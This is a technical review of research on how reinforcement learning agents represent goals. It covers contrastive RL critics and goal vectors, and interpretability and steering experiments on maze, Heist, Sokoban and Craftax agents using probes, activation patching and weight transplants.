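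In one maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to move away from the goal at first to get around a wall. With the goal fixed, a 4-layer critic's scores across the maze were high near the start, which is close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of the wall. With 64 layers, the scores were highest at the goal and fell gradually along the corridor that leads to it, so the deeper critic had learned something about the route.

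They also tested whether this knowledge extends to new pairs of start and goal. The robot trained only on pairs at most 3 units apart, then had to reach goals on the far side of a wall, the nearest 4 units away. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest goal. Those with 16 layers did moderately well, and those with 64 sometimes reached the hardest goal.

Deeper networks also explore more, so they could do better just because they collect better data. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect data while a deep network and a shallow one both learned from it. When the collecting agent used a deep network, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested. When it used a shallow network, both learners did poorly. So depth helps a network learn from good data but does not make up for missing data.

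Extra depth doesn't help with every kind of training. In preliminary tests on offline tasks from OGBench, networks with 4 layers often did best, and several temporal-difference methods didn't improve with more layers. The maze map is only one example, and it varies the robot's position while keeping the goal fixed, so the knowledge of the maze could be in φ(s, a) rather than in ψ(g).

### Does the goal vector need to encode distance?

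In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) propose describing a goal by its distance in steps from every state. On the five-by-five board, this would be a list of 25 numbers. They prove that this description contains enough information for the best possible policy, and report that learned approximations of it improved performance across 20 offline tasks.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, then tested how much the accuracy of these distances matters. They replaced the learned approximations with exact distances from up to 256 landmarks, which they could calculate because the mazes were simulated. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, and the exact distances were better in two and worse in one.

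The researchers also added noise to the distances of faraway goals until it partly reversed the ranking of those goals. In a large maze, this lowered the success rate by only 5 to 6 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Changing how the agent's own position was described had a far larger effect. When they added sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates to its input, one method's success rate in that maze rose from 32% to 84%.

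The noise was fixed throughout training, so each goal still had its own vector. An agent could learn how to act for each vector even if the numbers in it were poor estimates of distance. This may explain why the noise did so little harm, and it means good performance is weak evidence that a goal vector has a meaningful structure. The experiments covered only offline navigation, and some comparisons used just two random seeds.

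A goal representation can also encode distance perfectly and still be useless for choosing actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right. If the agent is at 5, the goals 4 and 6 are both one step away. A representation that keeps only the distance |s − g| between the agent's position s and the goal g predicts the value of both goals correctly, but the agent can't tell which way to go. A representation that keeps the difference s − g also gives the direction.

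They call a representation Z *action-sufficient* if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

which means that once we know the state S and the representation Z, the goal G tells us nothing more about the best action A. To see whether the distinction matters in practice, they trained policies to move cubes with a simulated robot arm. Some policies used a goal representation learned from value estimates, and others used one learned together with the policy. The first group did much worse, even though every policy received correct intermediate goals and the value estimates mostly rose along the route as they should. Contrastive reinforcement learning avoids this particular problem if its scores are accurate, because it scores each action separately.

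An earlier method used the agent's actions to define which goals are alike. Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, took a trained policy and measured how differently it acts for two goals, averaged over all the states it might be in:

D(g₁, g₂) = average over s of [ KL(π(· | s, g₁) ‖ π(· | s, g₂)) + KL(π(· | s, g₂) ‖ π(· | s, g₁)) ]

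KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Two houses on different roads are far apart by this measure even if their gardens touch. The researchers then trained a second network to give each state a vector, so that the distance between two vectors matched D. They report that these vectors generalised to new regions better than the policy did. The second network built the vectors from the policy's behaviour, so they do not show that the policy had anything similar inside it.

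### One commanded goal or many?

Varying the commanded goal is not always the best way to collect data. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained agents with contrastive reinforcement learning on three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. For each task, the agent pursued the same difficult goal in every episode, such as inserting a peg in a hole. Random actions never achieved any of the robot-arm goals in 600,000 episodes per task. The agents first succeeded after 3,197 to 15,895 episodes on average, depending on the task. Along the way, they learned to move the arm, then push the object, then pick it up. They did considerably better than agents whose commanded goals ranged from easy to hard.

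However, Liu and colleagues fixed only the commanded goal. The actor still trained on many goals drawn from the recordings, and it did worse when they trained it on only the hard goal. When the data came from many commanded goals, the same change helped slightly. The advantage also disappeared when they replaced the two vectors with one network that took the state, action and goal together.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, investigated why these agents explore. They show that, under certain assumptions, φ(s, a) comes to match the average vector of the states that follow the action. An agent that maximises its score therefore heads for states whose vectors resemble the goal's vector, ψ(g), whether or not those states are near the goal. At the start of training all the vectors are similar, so every state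 resembles the goal. Contrastive training has to tell visited states apart, and what they all share with the goal doesn't help, so their vectors turn away from ψ(g). The agent then prefers unvisited states. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent keeps returning.

The researchers compared one commanded goal with many in a four-room maze, without a neural network. A table stored a vector of 16 numbers for each state, and the agent knew where every move led. The goal was a random vector z that belonged to no state, so the agent could never reach it. Almost all states started with vectors close to z, but the states in two small patches, in different rooms, started with vectors perpendicular to it. One agent pursued z in every episode, while the other pursued a new random vector each time.

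The single-goal agent avoided the patches, and the states it visited became less and less similar to z. The random-goal agent entered the patches, which added states unlike z to its recordings. The vectors of the older states then had to differ from those of the new states too, which kept the older vectors from turning fully away from z. Even at the end of training, some regions still resembled the goal slightly more than others, and the agent often got trapped in them.

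The single-goal agent explored widely even though its goal, z, was unreachable. Eventually no state resembled z more than any other, and the agent wandered at random. Liu and colleagues had earlier given a neural network agent an impossible goal in a maze. That agent instead seemed to head for the goal and then got stuck, leaving a fair number of states unexplored. One possible but untested reason for the difference is that a network treats places near an impossible location as similar to it, whereas z had no location.

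These results concern how an agent should explore, so they don't count against goal randomisation as a way to produce goal representations. In the maze experiment, the "random goals" were random vectors, not random places in the maze, and neither agent was tested on reaching a variety of goals. The results do matter when training with randomised goals in a difficult environment, because if varying the commanded goal keeps the agent from ever reaching distant states, relabelling can't supply those states as training goals.

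### Changing the vectors

Bastankhah and colleagues also tested whether the goal vectors affect behaviour. In a maze with continuous movement, they gave every state in a small patch of one room the goal's own vector, ψ(g). The agent visited that room much more often, and it often detoured through the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave every state in a room −ψ(g) instead, the agent avoided the room and found other routes. However, these edits affected the agent while it was learning, so they do not show that editing ψ(g) could redirect a trained agent.

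In the version without a neural network, the agent could also pursue two goals at once. The researchers added the two goal vectors, rescaled the sum to length 1 and used it as the goal. The agent reached the two goals about equally often, and in many episodes it reached both.

Tests on finished policies have been less successful. *STAGE* (2026) describes a preliminary test on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. In 100 cases, the researchers changed the target in the instruction, stored the activations at layer 16 and patched them into a run with the original instruction. The action moved towards the one for the new target in only 37% of cases. On average, it ended up slightly further from that action (1.344) than before the patch (1.290). Patching the activations did not transfer the goal, even though a linear probe could read information about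 the target from them. The unedited layers may still carry the original goal. The same may be true of the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, where none of 456 single-layer patches changed the next move.

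## What has been found inside agents that must find the goal in what they see?

An agent given its goal as coordinates or an instruction starts with a description of it, but an agent that only sees its goal as an object on the screen has to pick it out from everything else in view. Researchers have looked inside three agents of the second kind: one that looks for cheese in a maze, one that collects keys and a gem, and one that pushes boxes onto targets. For all three, the position of the goal changed from level to level during training.

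### Cheese in a maze

The maze agent is one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues trained. Network n trained on mazes with the cheese in a random open square of the n by n region at the top right. Mini and colleagues mostly studied network 5, which trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes.

This network has 15 convolutional layers. Each one calculates its outputs from small patches of the layer below, using the same weights for every patch, so its channels keep the layout of the picture. Trim and Grayston (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the picture contains essentially four colours: two browns, grey and the yellow of the cheese. The 11 channels that track the cheese could therefore simply be responding to yellow.

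The evidence that the agent uses these channels comes mainly from patching. At forks in the maze, patching in a different cheese position changed the agent's most likely move far more often than patching in the same position (40% of mazes against 11%). Mini and colleagues also measured the effect at every open square, including those where the agent has no real choice to make, and compared the cheese channels with 11 others picked at random. The table shows the average change in the agent's action probabilities over 30 mazes:

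| Channels replaced | From a maze with the cheese in the same place | From a maze with the cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference only when the cheese channels were replaced, as it should if they carry that position. But replacing them had a larger effect than replacing the other channels even when the cheese was in the same place. In an informal account of the work, Mini and colleagues called these results somewhat weaker than expected. They suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, which would raise both figures.

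The agent went to a patched-in position if that position was near the usual top-right corner. If the position was far from the corner, the agent often ignored it and headed for the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese in such places. The channels seem to encode where the cheese is, and later layers determine whether the agent acts on that information.

### How far one activation can steer the agent

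Mini and colleagues could also draw the agent to a chosen place by raising a single activation in channel 55, one of the cheese channels. Replacing all the other values in that channel with a smooth background made little difference, so what matters seems to be the position of the peak. The same edit worked about as well in channel 88, but in channel 42 it affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze. The 11 channels therefore do not all work the same way, and the researchers wrote that they did not yet understand how the later layers use any of them.

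The control was only partial. The average probability of a correct move was 0.647. If that held for every move on a ten-move path, the agent would walk straight to the target about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), although it could still arrive after some wrong moves.

Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach. The unedited agent also rarely visits those squares, so low success there could mean either that the edit does nothing or that it raises a probability that was low to begin with. To tell which, Mini and colleagues divided the probability of each path with the edit by its probability without it. The edit raised the probability at every distance from the usual route, so it works throughout the maze but competes with the agent's tendency to go to the corner.

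The researchers could separately strengthen the agent's pull toward the top-right corner. They altered a maze so that its open squares reached further into that corner, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. When they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both edits had their usual effect. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, and that the maze determines which one it follows.

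### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to reach it?

A commenter on the informal account asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place, which in this case depends on where the cheese is. On this view, changing the cheese location encoded in the network is one way to change what the agent seeks.

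The cheese vector fits the belief reading quite well. In many mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The vector seems to represent something like "there is cheese here". That would explain why adding it had no effect, since the network had already detected the cheese. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

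The cheese channels count as a goal representation on either reading, because they track the current goal and help determine the agent's actions. The experiments don't show whether the network also has a separate pattern for "cheese is the thing to look for". It may not need one, because cheese was the rewarded object in every training maze, so the same weights can turn the cheese's position into a move in every episode.

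Trim and Grayston also looked inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, possibly the same one, mostly by eye. In one of the early layers, several channels marked the mouse but none clearly marked the cheese. They suggested that the agent might have learned to ignore the cheese, or that the picture was too coarse at that layer. When they grouped the pixels of the very first layer by their values across all channels, the cheese stood out, so a search for single channels can miss an object that several channels mark together. They do not report the size of the region where the cheese appeared in training, so we cannot tell from their result how that size affects the network.

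### Keys in a fixed order

Another group of researchers followed up the maze work by studying an agent that has several targets in each episode. In the game Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, opens the matching locks and takes a gem. The order is always blue key, green key, red key, gem, even though the level changes every time. The target therefore changes during an episode, and the agent can work out the current one from the items that are left.

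The researchers used a smaller network than the maze agent's, with five convolutional layers, and trained it for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. After it had mastered the game, they tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time, out of a habit it had learned in levels where the order mattered.

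To see how the network represents its target, researchers recorded its activations as the agent walked to an item at the end of a T-shaped maze. At each step, they swapped the item in the picture for each of the other three and recorded the activations again. The same channels responded to all four items, rather than one set responding to the blue key and another to the gem, but their average activation was higher for some items than for others. During the walk, the average activations for the four items rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a.

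High correlations are unsurprising here, because the four pictures at each step differed only in one small object. The T-shaped maze also contained only one item at a time, so the different levels could reflect the item's colour rather than its role as the current target.

Linear probes gave a clearer view of what each layer carries. One set of probes predicted the current target and another the direction in which the agent should move. The table gives their accuracy, with the layers running from input on the left to output on the right:

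| Probe for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The researchers interpret this as two stages, in which the network first identifies the target and then works out which way to go. The figures for the middle layers fit this interpretation, because the target is easiest to read at conv3a and the direction at fc2.

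The results at the two ends of the network are harder to interpret. In conv1a, the probe for the whole layer did no better than chance, yet several single channels identified the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. A linear probe on the whole layer could in principle use just one of those channels, so its failure may be due to a problem with how the probe learned. A similar problem may explain why neither the target nor the direction was readable from fc3, even though the agent moves competently.

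A score of 99.3% also does not show how much processing the network has done. The items are brightly coloured and always come in the same order, so the current target depends only on which colours are still on the board. A probe on the raw picture would show how much of the score comes from the picture alone.

### Redirecting the key collector

The researchers then added the same number to every activation in a layer. With +4.8 at conv4a, the agent in the cross-shaped maze went to the green key first 94% of the time. With −5.8, it went to the red key first 52% of the time. It could still find its way around the maze, but when the offset was very large it more often collected nothing. These edits controlled the agent's choice of item better than the subtraction method that had worked for the cheese.

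Changes in the activations during a normal episode explain part of this effect. At the start, the channels have strongly negative values along the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an item, the values around it jump to nearly zero. In one example from conv4a, a channel's average rose from −12.6 at the start of the episode to −0.8 near the end. A positive offset therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

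Because the order never varied in training, "the green key is the target" and "the blue key has gone" were always true at the same time. The offset may have changed the network's record of how far the game had progressed, and this in turn changed which key it chose. Training on levels with a different order each time would help to distinguish a record of the target from a record of progress.

The account based on game stages also leaves some results unexplained. No stage of the game comes before the blue key, so it is unclear why a negative offset should send the agent to the red key. At conv2a, a *positive* offset of just 0.30 made the agent choose the red key 75% of the time. The gem was easiest to select at conv1a, where the best offset worked in 50% of cases, compared with 3% at conv4a. The researchers had to try many offsets to find out what each one did.

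They also tested the negative regions directly by setting the activations over three arms of the maze to zero and leaving the fourth arm alone. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, although the others were open. When they shuffled the items between the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whichever items were there. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to cause this. These activations therefore affect the agent's choice based on location, not on which item is there.

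### Edits outside the normal range

In another experiment, the researchers changed one channel at one location and recorded which item the agent then pursued. Different values in the same channel could send the agent to different items. However, most successful edits used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of that channel's normal activations, which the network produces less than one time in a thousand.

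One likely reason is that many channels carry the signal together. To change the outcome by altering a single number, an experimenter has to make it large enough to outweigh all the others. Training never shaped how the network responds to numbers that large. Such an experiment shows what the weights can be made to do, but the network may use a different mechanism to choose between keys when it runs normally.

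Uniform offsets have a similar weakness. Each shifted value might occur somewhere in normal play, but a whole layer does not normally shift by the same amount everywhere. Setting a region to zero is closer to normal, because the network produces values near zero once the agent has collected an item there. Even so, it would be unusual for three arms to have zero values while their keys are still visible.

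To test whether each channel might be a mixture of simpler features, one for each item, the researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. Even with four times as many features as channels, single features still responded to several items at different levels. Most of the detailed results come from one saved copy of one network. Copies from other stages of training also had the negative regions, but the roles of particular channels drifted.

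### Plans in Sokoban

The Sokoban agent faces a new arrangement of walls, boxes and targets in every level, but its goal is always to put a box on every target. The network that Bush and colleagues studied has three recurrent layers, which pass information from one moment to the next, and it runs through them three times before each move. It trained for 250 million moves.

Bush and colleagues probed each square for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Together, the values for all the squares trace a route for the agent and a route for each box. The researchers call these routes the agent's plan.

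When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan predicted its later actions more and more accurately over those steps. Early in training, this extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point when the probes began to decode its plans well. Both findings suggest that the network builds the plan gradually and benefits from doing so.

To test whether the agent follows the plan, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the choice was between routes for the agent, and in others between routes for a box. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They ran each test on 200 levels, using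 five separately trained probes and, as a control, five random vectors of similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better than the random vectors in every comparison, and in the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan usually switched to the long route along with the behaviour. But for the agent's route, the random vectors' success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some of them must have worked quite often. Adding almost any large vector along the short route may sometimes make the agent avoid it. The strongest result for boxes is at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

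### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same design constructs its plans. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and found they could read the plan without a probe. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. They classed 59 channels as *path channels*, which hold the routes of the agent and the boxes. The other 37 include channels for the next move, channels for object locations and 21 that they could not interpret.

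They then erased what the channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute whatever it could from the current picture. Doing this to the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Because there are more path channels, they also did this to a random 37 of them, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

Editing the channels changed the agent's move as intended more often than editing along a probe's direction. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

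Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two squares right to reach a target. The weights that process the picture first activate path channels next to the box and next to the target. Other weights then extend these fragments square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until they meet. The fragments usually run straight and turn when the way ahead is blocked. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a failed path and erase it so that another can replace it. If two good routes remain, their directions suppress each other at the box's square until the stronger one dominates.

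Several edits support this account. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they removed the negative values, the agent ignored a wall. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, but it could solve a 40 by 40 level once they multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4. The main components also appeared in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

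### Why a plan is not a goal

The same plan can serve different goals, so reading an agent's plan may not reveal its goal. On the five-by-five board, "up four times, then right four times" suits both an agent that wants to reach the top-right corner and an agent that wants a coin that happens to be there.

Bush and colleagues took the labels for their probes from the agent's later behaviour, so probes could decode the plans of an agent with a proxy goal just as well. For example, if the CoinRun agent planned its jumps in advance, a probe might decode a competent plan for running past the coin.

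Their edits also changed the route but kept the goal of putting a box on every target. In the levels with two routes for a box, success meant that the agent still put every box on a target. A plan's destination can also change while the goal stays the same. Bush and colleagues show an example in which the agent reconsiders which target to use for a box.

Other parts of the network do carry information about the goal. Eight of the 96 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues examined mark objects, mostly targets. Signals from the targets start paths and stop them from continuing past the target. Erasing the non-path channels has only a small effect, but this doesn't show that the agent can do without the information, because the targets are visible at every step and the network can immediately locate them again.

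A direct test would be to write a false target into these channels and see whether the agent pushes a box to it. Neither study includes this test in its main experiments. In the 2024 study of the same kind of network, steering along a probe for the next target rarely worked, but the probe predicted the target poorly.

Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimiser, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The network clearly constructs and compares candidate paths, but it is less clear whether it also represents an objective, as the term requires. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

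The reward in Sokoban includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a path's activations does not reflect its length. The agent still tends to choose short routes because a short path from the target reaches the box first. This preference is a by-product of how the search runs and does not appear in the activations. The preference for targets over other squares likewise seems to depend on weights that are the same in every level and respond to how targets look.

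### Location, identity or plan

The three agents support different claims about what their networks represent:

| Agent | What varied in training | What an edit changed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | The cheese's position within a corner region | The place the agent heads for | The location of a target |
| Heist | Positions, and the current target in a fixed order | The places the agent avoids, and which item it takes first | Places still to visit; the target's identity is readable, but its role is uncertain |
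| Sokoban | Walls, boxes and targets | The route to the same result | A plan |

Only the maze agent comes close to being retargetable, and only to different locations. The Heist agent did switch between objects, but their order is fixed, so it is hard to tell a change of target from a change in the apparent stage of the game.

In all three networks, the activations carry information about things that varied during training, such as the position of the cheese or the layout of the boxes. Things that stayed the same, such as the value of cheese or the rule that boxes belong on targets, could be built into the weights. The argument for goal randomisation would predict this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that varying the goal caused the agent to use it, because the activations of a network that sees the whole picture would vary with the position of the cheese anyway.

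### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have run the same internal tests on two agents that differ only in whether their goal varied during training. Researchers would need this comparison to find out what varying the goal contributes.

Langosco and colleagues have already trained suitable agents. Their networks 1 and 15 have the same design and were both trained on randomly generated mazes, but the cheese was always in the corner square for network 1 and could be anywhere in a 15 by 15 region for network 15. Mini and colleagues briefly examined the other networks in the series, but they report only a behavioural analysis. They used three distances to predict whether each agent would go to the cheese: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner.

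In each of networks 3 to 15, the agent was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was more steps away or farther from the corner. A greater straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese had the same effect in nine of the 13 networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Mini and colleagues left out networks 1 and 2 because those agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five region. Those two agents have a fixed or nearly fixed goal, so they would be the most useful to look inside.

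Looking for cheese channels in network 1 and patching them would test whether the agent's goal representation depends on training with a varied goal. If some channels still marked the cheese but changing them did not affect the agent's path, variation would matter for using the cheese's position but not for detecting it. If no channels marked the cheese, variation would matter for detection as well. If the edits redirected the agent as they do in network 5, its goal representation would not depend on a varied goal. A convincing comparison would also need several random seeds, because there is only one network of each size.

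The Heist researchers suggest that agents with one target develop dedicated channels for it, while agents with several targets share channels between them. Their evidence is a comparison between their own agent and the maze agent, but the two also differ in game, network size and number of training levels, any of which could explain the result. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of randomising the target's position, because the agents differ in the number of targets per episode, and the maze agent's target, the cheese, also moved from maze to maze.

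Other studies come close to testing this. Bastankhah and colleagues compared exploration with one goal and with many, but they used a table of vectors instead of a trained network. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares navigation agents from environments of differing complexity, and describes internal representations that kept developing when behaviour did not change. If representations of goals also develop this way, a fair comparison of agents trained on one goal and on many would have to examine both at several points in training, because a difference between the finished networks could depend on when training stopped.

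## What is found when the agent is never told its current goal?

The maze, Heist and Sokoban agents could all see what they had to reach, but some agents can't tell from the scene what their goal is. For example, an agent might be in a room with a blue key and a purple key, with nothing to show which key currently earns the reward.

If an agent is never told its current goal and has no memory, it can hold the goal only in its weights, as with the invisible goal cell on the five-by-five board. An agent with memory, or with clues in its surroundings, might instead infer the goal as it goes along. An agent might also not represent a goal at all and have only habits that suit each situation.

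### Alternating between blue and purple keys

A 2024 blog post, *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, describes an agent that trained on two goals in turn. The agent navigates a 4 by 4 grid with a moving obstacle and three keys, one blue, one purple and one of another colour. Everything starts in a random place in each episode. In blue phases, the agent gets a reward close to 1 for picking up the blue key, or slightly less if it is slow, and 0.1 for any other key. In purple phases, it gets the high reward for the purple key instead. Hitting the obstacle reduces the reward by 1. Picking up any key ends the episode, so the agent can't try one key and then correct itself.

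The author switched the reward every 15 rollouts. A rollout is a batch of experience, here 512 moves in each of 32 copies of the game, after which training updates the weights. Each phase between switches therefore lasted about 246,000 moves. By the end of most phases, the agent's average return on the current colour was between 0.9 and 0.95. When training came back to a colour, the return started low and climbed again. The author found this pattern with all ten random seeds, although in some of them performance collapsed for a few phases before recovering.

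The agent did well on both colours only because each phase lasted long enough for training to change its weights. If the rewarded colour had changed at random every episode, an agent that always took the blue key would earn about 1 in half the episodes and 0.1 in the rest, an average of 0.55. This network has no memory, so it could do no better, apart from saving a few moves by taking the closer key. Goal randomisation in its usual form would therefore teach this agent to treat blue and purple alike.

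### A modular goal or fast relearning?

Early in training, the agent needed more than 15 rollouts to reach a return of about 0.9 on either colour. Later, it reached that return within a single phase. The author concludes that some structure useful for both colours persisted through each switch, and guesses that the network is modular. Since only the reward differs between phases, the author also hypothesises that the part of the network that chooses actions contains a modular goal representation.

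The agent must have retained something useful, but not necessarily a goal. To collect either key, it has to turn, move, avoid the obstacle and pick things up. Once it can do all this, it only has to learn which colour to go for, which should be quick however the network stores that information.

The input format may make it even quicker. The observation uses one-hot encoding, which gives each possible colour its own entry, set to 1 if the colour is present and 0 if not. Training could weaken the connections from the blue entries and strengthen those from the purple ones. The agent sees a 5 by 5 area, so there would probably be a separate blue entry for each of the 25 squares. If the network changed in this way, its colour preference would be spread across many connections, with no single setting that someone could switch from blue to purple.

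Other research makes fast relearning plausible. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) finds that large networks trained on a repeating cycle of tasks can start to recover a forgotten task before training returns to it. It also cites earlier evidence that networks learn faster and forget less as they learn more tasks. The blue and purple phases form a similar cycle of two tasks, but the key agent's network is small, so the finding about large networks may not apply to it.

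Traces of the old preference could also help. Brown and Young's agents, which also received no goal input, kept some of their first preferences after a second stage of 3 million steps. That stage was about 12 times as long as a phase in the key experiment. But these agents never met their old goal during the second stage, so training did not discourage them from seeking it. The key agent lost about 0.9 of reward whenever it took the old colour, which probably erased more of the preference.

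Rewarding keys of a third colour, such as yellow, after many blue and purple phases would help to separate these explanations. If the agent learned to collect yellow keys as quickly as it returned to blue ones, its general skills would be enough to explain the fast switching. If it returned to blue faster, the network must have kept something specific to blue.

Even that would not show whether the goal is represented in its own part of the network. The author saved copies of the network at the end of each phase and planned to look for the goal in them, and ideally to edit the weights so that the agent would collect yellow keys without retraining. No published follow-up seems to report the results, so the experiment is evidence about how quickly behaviour can change, and that the agent has a modular goal is still a hypothesis.

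### Looking for goals in Craftax

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of preliminary research from 2025, examined its agent's internals. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which it has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. It earns a reward the first time it completes each of many achievements. Some achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

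The author chose Craftax because it has no single end goal and the same skills are useful for many tasks. These properties might encourage an agent to develop one general way of reasoning that it can direct at different goals. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had about 5 million parameters and access to its past observations, and it trained for a billion steps. Its input described its surroundings and inventory but did not indicate which achievement to work on next.

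The author trained linear probes to predict four things from the activations:

- the next achievement the agent would complete
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square it would interact with

The probes were accurate, but probes on the raw observation were about as accurate. In Craftax, the surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. An agent that has the materials for a pickaxe and is next to a crafting table will probably make a pickaxe. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

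From these results, the author concludes that the agent does not appear to represent goals explicitly. The probe comparison supports a weaker claim, that a linear probe finds no sign that the network inferred a goal. The network could still use goal information that is just as easy to read from the input. For example, the maze agent's cheese channels encode a position that is visible in the picture, yet editing them redirected the agent.

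The comparison is more informative about memory. If the agent had chosen a target many steps earlier and remembered it even when the current observation gave no hint of it, its activations should have predicted its next achievement better than the observation did, but with a linear probe they did not.

### A weak signal in a similar game

Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, had run a similar test on an agent that played Crafter, a simpler game of the same kind with 22 achievements. Their linear probe predicted the next achievement correctly 44.9% of the time, but with low confidence, giving the right answer a median probability of 0.240. The researchers took this to mean that the network's representation was not strongly related to the next achievement.

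An expert policy collected the episodes for this test, so the probe was predicting the expert's next achievement. The score may therefore reflect which achievements were within reach more than what the tested agent was trying to do.

Moon and colleagues then added a second training objective, which pulled the network's representation of each state and action towards its representation of the next achievement. With it, the agent unlocked all 22 achievements within a million steps, and the researchers report state-of-the-art results for that amount of training. Information about the next achievement therefore seems useful in such a game, even though the network encoded it only weakly when trained on reward alone.

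### Transplanting weights

After the steering failed, the Craftax study turned to the agent's weights. It trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a reward for only one of 12 things: hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; making torches or arrows; gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; and placing stone on water or on lava. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights.

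The author then ranked each copy's weights by how much they had changed, and transplanted only the most changed ones into the original agent. In tests of 1,000 episodes per reward, transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

Further checks suggest that these weights are related to the tasks. When the author repeated the extra training with five different seeds, many of the same weights changed the most each time. Two random sets of 0.5% of the weights would share only about 0.5% of their members, and five would share almost none. Similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also had considerable overlap in the weights that changed the most. When the author transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, averaging any that were in both sets, the agent usually pursued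 both tasks.

### Reflexes or a shared evaluator?

The author interprets the agent as having goal-specific reflexes, which are learned direct associations between situations and actions, such as mining coal when coal is nearby and it has the right pickaxe. On this account, retraining an agent to gather coal strengthens the many associations involving coal. There is no general goal slot, meaning one place in the network where someone could write any goal and have the rest of the network pursue it. Each goal has its own weights, and it is unclear how to use transplants to give the agent an arbitrary goal. The author calls the evidence inconclusive on whether these weights evaluate actions against a goal.

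A network could produce the same results with a shared evaluator, which estimates how valuable each object is, and one general routine for reaching the most valuable object. The rules for earning rewards never changed during the original training, so the network could store the value of a cow as a constant in its weights. Retraining would raise that value by changing a few weights, and the agent would start hunting cows. An observer could not easily tell this agent from one with stronger cow-hunting reflexes.

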